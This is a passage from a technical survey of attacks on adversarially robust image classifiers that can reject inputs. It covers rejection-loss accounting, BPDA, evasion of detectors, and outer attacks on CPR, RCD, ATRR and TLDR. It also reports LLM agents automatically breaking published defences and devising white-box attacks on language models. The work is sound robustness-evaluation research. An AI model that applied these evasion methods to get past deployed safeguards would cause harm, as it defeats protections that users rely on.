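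| Distance to boundary | Wrong answer accepted within the budget? | Smallest change that forces a rejection | Loss with linear ramp | Loss without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | No | 5 | 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 | 1 |
| 9 | No | 7 | 1 − 7/8 = 0.125 | 0 |
| 12 | No | 10, outside the budget | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The error curve gives the same answer. The inputs at 3 and 5 are errors at every α, so the curve starts at 0.4. The input at 7 becomes an error at α = 5/8 = 0.625, which raises the curve to 0.6, and the input at 9 raises it to 0.8 at α = 7/8 = 0.875. The area under the curve is 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.50.

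For the input at 7, a mild rejection replaces a wrong answer and lowers the loss by 0.625. Rejection raises the loss by 0.125 for the input at 9, which the base model would have classified correctly under any perturbation within the budget. With these settings, whether rejection helps overall depends on how many inputs lie between 6 and 8 units from the boundary, where it helps, and how many lie between 8 and 10, where it hurts. Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues gives the general formula for a base model with no errors on clean data.

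The effect of the choice of rejection loss is easier to see with a larger radius. With a radius of 4, the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only on the input at 3, but the smallest changes that force a rejection on the inputs at 5, 7, 9 and 12 are now 1, 3, 5 and 8, respectively.

| Cost of rejection | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | No rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, except on clean inputs (α = 0) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
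| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Same as a wrong answer (α = 1) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The larger radius is better if the penalty for rejection falls quickly, and the smaller one if it falls slowly. If rejection is penalized as much as a wrong answer, the base model does best on its own.

Chen and colleagues' MNIST results show a similar reversal at the training budget of 0.3. When the only rejections counted are those of clean inputs, CPR on an adversarially trained network has a total robust loss of 0.039, against 0.060 for a TRADES network with a confidence threshold. Under the ramp with t = 2, CPR's loss is 0.133 and the TRADES network's is 0.075. With t = 4, CPR is slightly ahead, at 0.059 against 0.065. Chen and colleagues explain that small changes to MNIST digits are easy to classify correctly, while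 CPR tends to reject large ones, and these rejections add more to the loss under the slower ramp. Their main comparison omits the linear ramp, under which those rejections would add even more.

### Should rejecting a larger change cost less?

Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier should not reject a slightly altered input that it could have classified correctly. CCAT often rejects such inputs. Inputs with larger changes are harder to classify, and rejecting them may be the best available response.

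Results on MNIST support this well. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits within a set budget so that people would read them as different digits. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the people shown the image agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.3, an automated method succeeded on 21% of images and manual editing on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%, respectively.

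If a 3 now looks like a 5, the classifier should not have to answer "3". But all the measures above compare its answer with the original class, so they would count "5" as an error. Rejection is then the only output besides the original label that can avoid the full penalty, so a small penalty for rejecting makes sense.

This argument is much weaker for CIFAR-10. Even the largest allowed change, 8 brightness levels, barely alters how a photograph looks, so a person can still name the object. A lower penalty for rejection therefore has to be justified by the difficulty of the task for current networks rather than by ambiguity in the image. A developer may be willing to make that allowance.

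Distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph. One replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds random noise, but both changes have an ℓ2 size of 19. A rejection loss based only on distance penalizes both rejections equally, even though only the first image no longer shows a goldfinch. Switching to another simple distance would not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

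A more basic objection is that the people who bear the cost of a rejection usually do not know how far the input was altered. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives additional medical tests and passing a caller to a customer representative as examples of what a rejection can cost. The price of a medical test does not depend on how many brightness levels an attacker changed. Similarly, when a car's classifier rejects a speed-limit sign, the consequences depend on the road, the traffic and whether a driver is ready to take over.

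For such cases, a constant cost is more natural. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier and a separate rejection function against attacks, with a cost of 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, whatever the size of the change. It requires c to be between 0 and 1/2. At c = 0 the classifier could reject everything, and above 1/2 there is no reason to reject, because with two classes a random guess is wrong only half the time. Chen and colleagues list *ATRO* among the studies in which rejecting an altered input is not an error, but its loss does include a cost for such rejections.

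In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) also use a constant rejection cost below 1/2. Chen and colleagues had proposed a cost that falls with distance a year earlier. The loss with a constant cost is difficult to train for because it jumps between fixed values, so developers have to minimise a smoother substitute. They show that for linear classifiers, no convex substitute can guarantee that minimising it also minimises the intended loss.

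With a constant cost c, the five inputs in the example with radius 2 have losses of 1, 1, c, c and 0, so the total robust loss is (2 + 2c)/5. Rejection improves on the base model's 0.60 only if c is below 0.5. The linear ramp gives the selective classifier a lower loss than a constant cost of 0.3 would (0.52), because both rejections that matter happen far from the clean input.

The ramp can still be useful as a measure of how avoidable a rejection was, rather than how much it harms the user. There is also a practical reason to penalise rejections of small changes more heavily. Camera noise and image compression often alter pictures slightly, so an overly sensitive classifier may reject ordinary images even without an attack. However, these changes are much less likely to trigger a rejection than a deliberate search is, so the inner attack's success rate would overstate this problem.

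Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of a rejection may depend on the input as well as on the distance, and leave such losses to future work. Their definition of total robust loss would still apply, but the error curve would no longer be enough to compute it. The curve shows how many inputs the attacker can force the classifier to reject at each distance, but not which ones. A tester would also need to record, for each input, whether the outer attack succeeded and the smallest change that forced a rejection. The tester could then estimate the loss for any cost that varies by input, as long as the cost does not rise with distance.

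## What makes an attack adaptive

The costs in the previous section assume the attacker finds the most damaging altered image within the budget. A tester can only run particular attacks, and their results depend on whether they were designed for the defence being tested.

For Athalye and colleagues, an attack is adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence, uses knowledge of those details, and is limited only by the threat model (the stated limits on what the attacker knows and how far an input may change). If the designers change a threshold or a consistency radius after seeing the results, they have a new defence, which needs a new attack. Athalye and colleagues also object to capping the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust. This objection applies to CPR, which slows every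 step of an attack by running its own search.

### Attacks that are not adaptive

A strong attack need not be adaptive. Suppose a tester attacks a classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.5 by running thousands of PGD steps on the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class. In the dog example, an altered image with probabilities of 0.10 for dog, 0.45 for frog and 0.45 for ship has a loss of 2.30. The earlier frog image, with a confidence of 0.60, has a loss of about 1.2. Maximising the loss therefore favours the image that the classifier rejects over the one that it accepts as a frog, and running more steps would not change this. Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent because even maximising it perfectly may not produce a successful attack.

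A transfer attack searches for adversarial examples on a substitute network and then tries them on the real one. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if they were trained from different random weights, so many of these examples fail on the real network. Tramèr and colleagues say the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A transfer attack therefore usually cannot refute a claim that a defence withstands attack on 50% of images.

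*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studies detectors, which are models or statistical tests that flag altered inputs so that the classifier can reject them. It distinguishes three attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector was trained but has to train a substitute for it. A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attacker's images also fails against the other two attackers, but catching those images is very little evidence that it would stop the others.

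### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined. One of these detectors adds a class for altered images, much as RCD later did. To build it, Grosse and colleagues generated adversarial examples against an ordinary network, gave them the new label, and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset.

This second network detected almost all the images from FGSM and from an older attack that changes only a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner then tried their own, stronger attack on the original network, and the second network still flagged 98.5% of the results on MNIST. None of these attacks targeted the second network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same algorithm on it, the attack succeeded every time. The extra class raised the average ℓ2 change the attack needed by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

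Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against a perfect-knowledge attacker and three added a little. The remaining two helped only on simple datasets.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences included some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen defences, which shows that including one was not enough. One of the thirteen is *The Odds are Odd*, a detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that rejects an image if random noise changes its logits in an unusual way.

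For each class other than the predicted one, the detector computes

score = (average lead of the predicted class without noise) − (average lead with noise),

where the lead is the predicted class's logit minus the other class's logit. It rejects the image if any score exceeds a threshold. To take invented numbers, an ordinary photograph of a frog might have a lead of 6 over "dog" without noise and 5 with it, for a score of 1. A typical PGD image might have a lead of 20 that drops to 8, for a score of 12.

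The designers did test an attack that accounted for the noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This made the wrong prediction more stable under noise, but PGD still pushed the lead without noise far above that of any ordinary image, so the score stayed high.

Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image x′ with nearly the same logits as an unaltered image x_t from another class, minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², where z gives the logits. The detector caught only 17% of these images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detection rate fell to 0%. The detector's designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% at the same budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

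The classifier in this experiment was not adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work less well on adversarially trained networks, where it is hard to make one image's logits match another's. Most of the rejection rules that Chen and colleagues compared use such networks, so a tester could not simply reuse this attack on them.

### Obfuscated gradients

An attacker may have the right goal and still fail because the gradients give no useful direction. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients when it follows from the design of the defence, whether or not the designers intended it. They describe three forms:

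- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. EOT is the usual remedy.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence feeds an image through a network many times in a row.

A tester should be suspicious if one step of an attack does better than many steps, if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. The attack should also succeed more often as the allowed change to the image grows, and it should succeed on every image when there is no limit. This last check also works for a classifier that rejects inputs, because an attacker with no limit on the change can replace a picture of a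 dog with an ordinary picture of a frog that the classifier accepts.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, is a clear example of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction to step in. The designers built an attack for the encoded values and reported that, with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10. But adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, and a black-box attack beating a white-box one is one of the warning signs.

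### Approximating the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues deal with shattered gradients using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the output from the image, and the backward pass works back from the output to find how each pixel value affects it. BPDA runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of the step that shatters the gradients with the derivative of a similar, smooth function.

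The BPDA attack on thermometer encoding replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope on the backward pass. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Using the smooth function on the forward pass too worked far less well, because the attacker then optimises against a smoothed version of the defence instead of the real one. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly inaccurate.

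If the troublesome step returns an image close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns the input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. Chen and colleagues use BPDA in their attacks on CPR because T(x), the image that CPR's search produces, has no simple formula and is not differentiable everywhere. Treating T(x) as x on the backward pass is reasonable here, as the chain rule shows.

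Let φ be a score that the attacker computes from the base model's output at T(x), such as the log-probability of "frog". Write T(x) = x + d(x), where d(x) is the shift that CPR's search adds. The chain rule gives

∇ₓ φ(T(x)) = (I + J_d(x))ᵀ · g, with g = ∇φ evaluated at T(x).

I is the identity matrix, and J_d(x) holds the derivatives of the shift with respect to each pixel value of x. Treating T(x) as x means dropping J_d(x), which leaves g. The attacker runs CPR's search exactly, computes the gradient at the image the search returns, and uses that gradient to update x.

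J_d can be large even when the shift is small. For example, the function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 from x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. In CPR, however, each step of the search changes each pixel value by a fixed amount, up or down depending only on the sign of a gradient. A small enough change to x normally leaves all these signs the same, so the shift stays constant and J_d is zero. The identity therefore gives the correct derivative at almost every point.

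The gradient does not account for the sudden jumps in T(x) when signs flip. If r is the consistency radius, the shift in any pixel value lies between −r and r, so a flip can change that shift by at most 2r, which is 2.8 brightness levels on SVHN and CIFAR-10. As long as the base model's output changes little over such a distance, the gradient remains a good guide from one step of the attack to the next.

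The approximation becomes unreliable when the radius is large or the base model's gradients change direction over very short distances. T(x) may then jump at nearly every attack step, and the attacker can learn little about the next step from the current gradient. The risk is greater on MNIST, where a jump can reach 51 levels, or two-thirds of the training budget.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. An attack that treated the whole procedure as the identity left one CIFAR-10 model with 35% accuracy, and averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions reduced this to 15%. They then checked the identity assumption and found that the reconstruction did almost nothing, leaving an image much like the one with the pixels missing. But treating the deletion step more exactly did not improve the attack. The network was moderately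 robust even without the procedure, and no attack on it alone got accuracy below 10%, so the crude approximation had weakened the attack only slightly.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Even with good gradients, an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted has two goals, and changes that serve one may work against the other. The traditional approach is to minimise a weighted sum,

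L(x′) + λ · D(x′),

where L is low when the classifier returns the attacker's target class, D is low when the detector accepts the image, and λ sets the balance. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. If λ is too large, the search may keep making an image more acceptable to the detector long after the detector would have accepted it, while the classifier still gets it right. They call this perturbation waste, because the attacker is using up a limited budget on a goal already met. The right λ may also change during the search, so that no single value works throughout.

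In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had avoided the weighted sum when attacking a detector by Gong and colleagues, which was a separate network from the classifier. They combined the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for rejection, whose logit was (detector logit + 1) × (largest class logit). For the altered image with a logit of 1.9 for frog, a detector logit of 0.3 gives a rejection logit of 2.47, so the combined classifier rejects the image. A detector logit of −0.3 gives a rejection logit of 1.33, so the answer is "frog". An ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier then optimizes for both misclassification and acceptance, and it succeeded every time.

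Bryniarski and colleagues offer two more general methods. Selective gradient descent takes steps against the classifier until it returns the target class, then steps against the detector, and switches back whenever the classifier stops returning the target class. These steps can undo each other when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal gradient descent reduces this problem by removing the part of each step that affects the other goal.

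Let u be the direction that best fools the classifier and v the direction that best satisfies the detector. When working on the classifier, the attacker moves along

u − (u · v / ‖v‖²) v.

For an image with two pixel values, suppose u = (2, 1) and v = (−1, 1). Moving along u makes the detector more likely to flag the input, since u · v = −1. The corrected direction is (1.5, 1.5), which still helps against the classifier and, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score unchanged. If u and v point in exactly opposite directions, the corrected direction is zero, and the attacker needs another method.

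They tested both methods on four detectors that no one had yet broken. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 brightness levels) when the detector rejected 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Designers' own tests | Orthogonal steps | Selective steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
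| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM features) | 3% | 98.8% | not run |

At a budget of 0.031, close to the usual 8/255, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Neither method was always better at the smaller budget, which is a reason to try both. The researchers advise against applying their method blindly to new defences.

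Alternating between goals doesn't help if one of the goals is wrong. Asymmetrical adversarial training, another of the thirteen defences from 2020, has a separate detector for each class and uses only the one for the class that the classifier returns. Its designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. The detector with the highest score might not be the one the defence would use. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, made the classifier return it, and raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class, which reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

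An attacker doesn't always need a combined loss. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, also among the thirteen, rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's class. An adversarial example must therefore be neither too close to a class boundary nor too far from one. The designers attacked the defense with a sum of four loss terms, using BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

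### A detector from 2026

Designers now commonly test a detector with an attack that targets the detector's own score. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a detector that compares a batch of images with a set of clean images and flags the batch if the two differ too much. The detector combines two measures. Variance discrepancy compares how widely the network's internal features spread within each set. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares how those features vary when random noise is added to each image.

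The adaptive version of PGD raises the classifier's loss while lowering the score of the detector under test. The table shows how often each detector flagged batches made up entirely of CIFAR-10 images altered within a perturbation budget of 4/255, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
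| Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Under ordinary PGD, variance discrepancy looks perfect and the second measure looks unnecessary. The benefit of combining them appears only under the adaptive attack. The 81.8% is still an upper bound, since balancing the attacker's two goals better might lower it.

These rates also can't be compared with those for classifiers that judge each image separately, because an attacker can hide a few altered images among clean ones. When ordinary PGD was used to alter a fifth of the images in each batch of 50, USAD flagged 35% of the batches.

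### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Part of their evidence was that AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to detectors. They also argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

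According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best method against image defences had historically been for a person to write attack code, which then found adversarial examples automatically. It was an open question whether a machine could write the code too.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents based on large language models. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent has to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then extend it to a full iterative attack. It succeeds if accuracy under attack falls below half of clean accuracy.

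With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model on published defences in that version of the study, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences running and made 22 differentiable. The single step worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. Most failures to make a defence differentiable came from parts with no obvious smooth substitute. When gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix.

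In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences. The best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified defences. The 37% is an underestimate of what the agents could do, because some of the published defences, such as TRADES, are fairly robust. TRADES has a clean accuracy of 85.4% in the benchmark, so an attack would have to bring it below 42.7% to break it, but the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues left a TRADES model at 53.07%.

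These results also come from models that are well over a year old. *Claudini* (2026) has since shown that AI agents can devise white-box attacks that outperform more than 30 existing methods against language models. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as a minimum standard for testing defences.

The 2020 claim still holds for any fixed set of attacks, because a designer can always find a defence that the set handles badly. It no longer holds for attack design in general, since agents have written successful attacks on published defences. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. None of the agents in the first version of the study produced a working attack on Chen and colleagues' code for CPR, which is included in the benchmark. In the same study, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow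 software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have.

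## Outer attacks, which seek wrong answers that are accepted

Suppose a selective classifier rejects every image that its base model labels with confidence below 0.8. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the base model labels it "frog" with confidence 0.50, the base model is wrong, but the selective classifier rejects the image. If the confidence reaches 0.95, the selective classifier accepts the image and returns "frog". Many ordinary attacks stop as soon as the label changes. Some look for the smallest alteration that changes the label, which leaves the image beside a class boundary, where the two leading classes are about equally likely and confidence is at most about 0.50.

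The extra distance can be measured in logits. In the earlier example of a dog altered to look like a frog, the logits for dog and ship are 1.2 and 0.1. If those two stay fixed, the answer becomes "frog" once the frog logit passes 1.2, but a confidence of 0.8 requires a logit of 2.87, and a confidence of 0.95 requires 4.43. An outer attack therefore needs an objective that keeps rewarding progress after the answer has changed. The right objective depends on the rejection rule.

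### Raising confidence in one wrong class

For confidence thresholds, Chen and colleagues use the high-confidence misclassification outer attack (HCMOA). Write h_j(z) for the probability that the network gives class j on an image z. For each wrong class j, the attack searches the full budget around the clean image x for

x″_j = the z within ε of x that maximises log h_j(z).

It then keeps the candidate x″_j with the highest log h_j(x″_j). With ten classes, the attack runs nine separate searches. Attacks on CCAT use the same objective.

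The loop over classes is the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues, and it is more useful when the classifier has a rejection threshold. Suppose the attacker can raise the probability of "frog" to at most 0.70 and that of "ship" to 0.90. A search that targets only "frog", because it is the nearer class, ends in a rejection, even though the attacker could have found an image that the classifier would accept as a ship.

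If the threshold is above one half, keeping only the strongest of the nine candidates misses no successful attack. Any class with more than half the probability is the network's answer, so the classifier fails exactly when some wrong class can reach the threshold. If the strongest candidate doesn't reach it, none of the others do.

With a lower threshold, the objective no longer matches the rule exactly. At a threshold of 0.4, an image with probabilities of 0.45 for dog and 0.42 for frog scores higher than one with 0.39 for dog and 0.41 for frog. But the classifier correctly labels the first image a dog, and only the second is a successful attack.

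### Why the objectives use logarithms

For every defence they attack, Chen and colleagues maximise log p to raise a probability p and −log p to lower it. When the objective contains only one probability, the logarithm does not change which image is best. It also does not change the direction of a plain PGD step, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

The logarithm keeps the gradient from becoming tiny when the target class's probability, p, is small. As that class's logit rises, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p) and log p at a rate of 1 − p. If p is one in a million, the first rate is also about one in a million, while the second is almost 1.

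Logarithms matter more when acceptance depends on two quantities. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a high value cannot make up for a very low one. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have the same sum as 0.50 and 0.50, but their products are about 0.05 and 0.25. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p, divided by p, which gives more weight to the lower probability.

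### Avoiding the rejection class

RCD rejects an image when its extra class has the largest logit. An ordinary untargeted attack treats that class as another wrong answer and may stop when the network outputs it. In the earlier example with a rejection logit of 2.3, the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.32 and the rejection class 0.47, so RCD rejects the image. The untargeted attack would still count this as a success because the output is no longer "dog".

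The outer attack for RCD maximises log h_j(z) for each class j except the true class and the rejection class. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the total of the others, including the rejection class. If the search lowers the rejection logit to 1.5 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probability of "frog" rises to 0.43 and the classifier accepts the image as a frog.

This objective also doesn't quite match the attack's goal. It gives a higher score to an image with 0.45 for frog and 0.50 for rejection than to one with 0.40 for frog and 0.30 each for dog and rejection, although the classifier accepts only the second. A tester could instead maximise the target's logit minus the largest of all the other logits, including the rejection logit. This difference is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

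### Deceiving the rectified confidence

ATRR multiplies the classifier's confidence by a score A(z) from its additional network and rejects the image if the product is too low. The outer attack therefore maximises

log [A(z) · h_j(z)] = log A(z) + log h_j(z)

for each wrong class j. HCMOA ignores A(z) and might settle on an image with a frog probability of 0.95 and a score of 0.4. Its rectified confidence is 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. The ATRR attack would prefer an image with a frog probability of 0.70 and a score of 0.9, which passes with 0.63.

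Such an image can exist only where A(z) is badly wrong. If the frog probability is 0.70, the dog probability is at most 0.30, and the ideal score is at most 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. To pass the threshold, the attacker needs an image that the additional network scores at about 0.71 or more. That network is differentiable, so PGD can search for its errors directly.

### Keeping a wrong answer stable under CPR

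CPR accepts an image z as a frog if the base model answers "frog" both at z and at T(z), the nearby image that CPR's own search finds. The consistent high-confidence misclassification outer attack (CHCMOA) maximises

log h_j(z) + log h_j(T(z))

for each wrong class j, using BPDA for the second term. If the two probabilities multiply to more than one half, each of them must be above one half, and CPR is certain to accept the image.

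Below that value, keeping only the strongest candidate can discard a successful attack. Suppose the frog candidate has a frog probability of 0.99 at z but 0.40 at T(z), where "dog" has 0.55. The ship candidate has a ship probability of 0.60 at z and 0.55 at T(z). The products are 0.40 and 0.33, so the selection rule keeps the frog candidate, which CPR rejects, and discards the ship candidate, which CPR would accept. A tester can avoid this by running the classifier on all nine candidates, which takes little compute.

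The objective also behaves oddly near the class boundary, because CPR always searches away from the current answer. While the answer is still "dog", T(z) is further from "dog" than z is, which raises the frog probability, but once the answer is "frog", T(z) moves back towards "dog". The invented example below has two classes, a straight boundary and a consistency radius of 2 units. Its frog logit exceeds its dog logit by half the distance past the boundary.

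| Position of z | Frog probability at z | Position of T(z) | Frog probability at T(z) | Objective | CPR's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of the boundary | 0.18 | 1 short | 0.38 | −2.68 | dog |
| 0.5 short | 0.44 | 1.5 past | 0.68 | −1.21 | reject |
| 0.5 past | 0.56 | 1.5 short | 0.32 | −1.71 | reject |
| 3 past | 0.82 | 1 past | 0.62 | −0.68 | frog |
| 5 past | 0.92 | 3 past | 0.82 | −0.28 | frog |

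The objective drops as the image crosses the boundary. The gradient points towards "frog" on both sides, so PGD steps of a fixed size carry the search across. A search limited to steps that improve the objective could get stuck just short of the boundary. The drop does not lead to a wrong final choice in this example, because every image that CPR accepts as a frog scores higher than every image short of the boundary.

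Chen and colleagues also run HCMOA on CPR because they expect CPR's search to have difficulty changing a wrong answer when the base model is very confident in it. In the example above, HCMOA and CHCMOA push the image in the same direction. They differ when the base model is confident at z but much less confident a short distance away, because only CHCMOA takes the nearby confidence into account. CHCMOA was stronger in their tests, but each of its steps on CIFAR-10 takes 12 forward and 12 backward passes through the network, compared with one of each for HCMOA.

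### A loss based on distance from the boundary

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, take a different approach to the same kind of defence. Four of the six authors also worked on CPR. Like CPR, their classifier uses PGD to look for a different prediction nearby, within a distance they call the rejection radius. Their attack maximises a rejection-aware loss,

L_REJ(z, y) = L_CE(z, y) + λ′ · ‖z − p(z)‖,

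where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the true class y, and p(z) is the point within the rejection radius of z that maximises

(second-highest probability) − (highest probability).

This difference is zero on a class boundary and negative everywhere else. If a boundary passes within the radius, p(z) lies on it, and the second term of the loss measures how far z is from that point. Otherwise, p(z) normally lies at the edge of the radius, and the distance is the largest possible. In the example above, with a radius of 2, an image 0.5 units past the boundary has a distance of 0.5, and images 3 and 5 units past it both have a distance of 2.

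The measure is imperfect because every boundary point within the radius gives the same maximum, so the search for p(z) may not find the nearest one. The search takes ten PGD steps, each 15% of the radius.

This attack does not loop over target classes. With cross-entropy alone, the attack could stop at the earlier image, whose probability is split evenly between "frog" and "ship". That image lies on the boundary between the two classes, so the distance term pushes it clearly into one or the other.

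Palumbo and colleagues set λ′ to zero until the base model's answer changes, because before then the distance term would push the image away from the boundary it has to cross. They also treat p(z) as constant when computing the gradient, so the term pushes z directly away from p(z). CHCMOA makes the opposite approximation, that T(z) moves along with z, which would be useless here because z − p(z) would never change. They also tried differentiating through the search for p(z), but this took a very large amount of computation and did not improve their results.

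For each dataset, they compared the losses on one fixed, adversarially trained network that can reject inputs. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured, counting rejections of altered images as correct.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.0% | 59.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 97.7% | 52.4% |
| PGD on L_REJ, with p(z) chosen to maximise cross-entropy | 97.4% | 47.0% |
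| PGD on L_REJ | 97.3% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, running only AutoAttack would have overstated robustness by at least 13.4 percentage points. AutoAttack usually does better than plain PGD against classifiers that always answer. It does worse here, probably because it counts an image as broken and stops attacking it once the base model's answer changes. Most of the benefit of L_REJ over cross-entropy comes from having a distance term at all, since the more careful choice of p(z) lowers accuracy by only another 1.2 points.

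The comparison between losses is more reliable than the accuracy figures. Palumbo and colleagues report 63.4% accuracy in their main results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with rejection under PGD on L_REJ, against 45.8% here. The reason for the gap is unclear, but they may have trained the two networks separately or used different rejection radii.

The 2023 version also describes a multi-targeted loss that closely resembles CHCMOA. For each wrong class, it adds the cross-entropy at z to the highest cross-entropy within the rejection radius, and minimises the sum. The text describes L_REJ as potentially much stronger, but the results table has no row for the multi-targeted loss. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), omits the comparison. It is therefore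 still unclear which of the two is stronger.

The ICML version also checks the attack itself with the binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which modifies a network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the budget, then measures how often the attack finds one. A reliable attack should succeed at least 95% of the time. PGD on L_REJ succeeded about 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 93.5% and 95.3% on MNIST, depending on the difficulty setting. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence of reliability than the 97% suggests, because random sampling also succeeded more than 81% of the time.

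### Attacking a defence that retrains on the test images

Palumbo and colleagues designed L_REJ mainly to attack their own defence, TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). A transductive defence waits for a batch of unlabelled test images and then trains on them. TLDR combines ordinary adversarial training on labelled images with an extra term that keeps the network's prediction stable around each test image, and then applies the rejection check. TLDR's theory suggests a rejection radius of a third of the budget, but the experiments use a quarter, which is 2 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

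An attacker cannot run PGD on the final network, because the defender trains it only after receiving the altered images and uses random numbers the attacker does not know. The attacker can train a substitute in the same way, but the real network will adapt to whatever images the attacker submits.

The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) deals with this by simulating the defender repeatedly. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) sets out the loop:

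1. Train a network as the defender would, starting with the clean test images.
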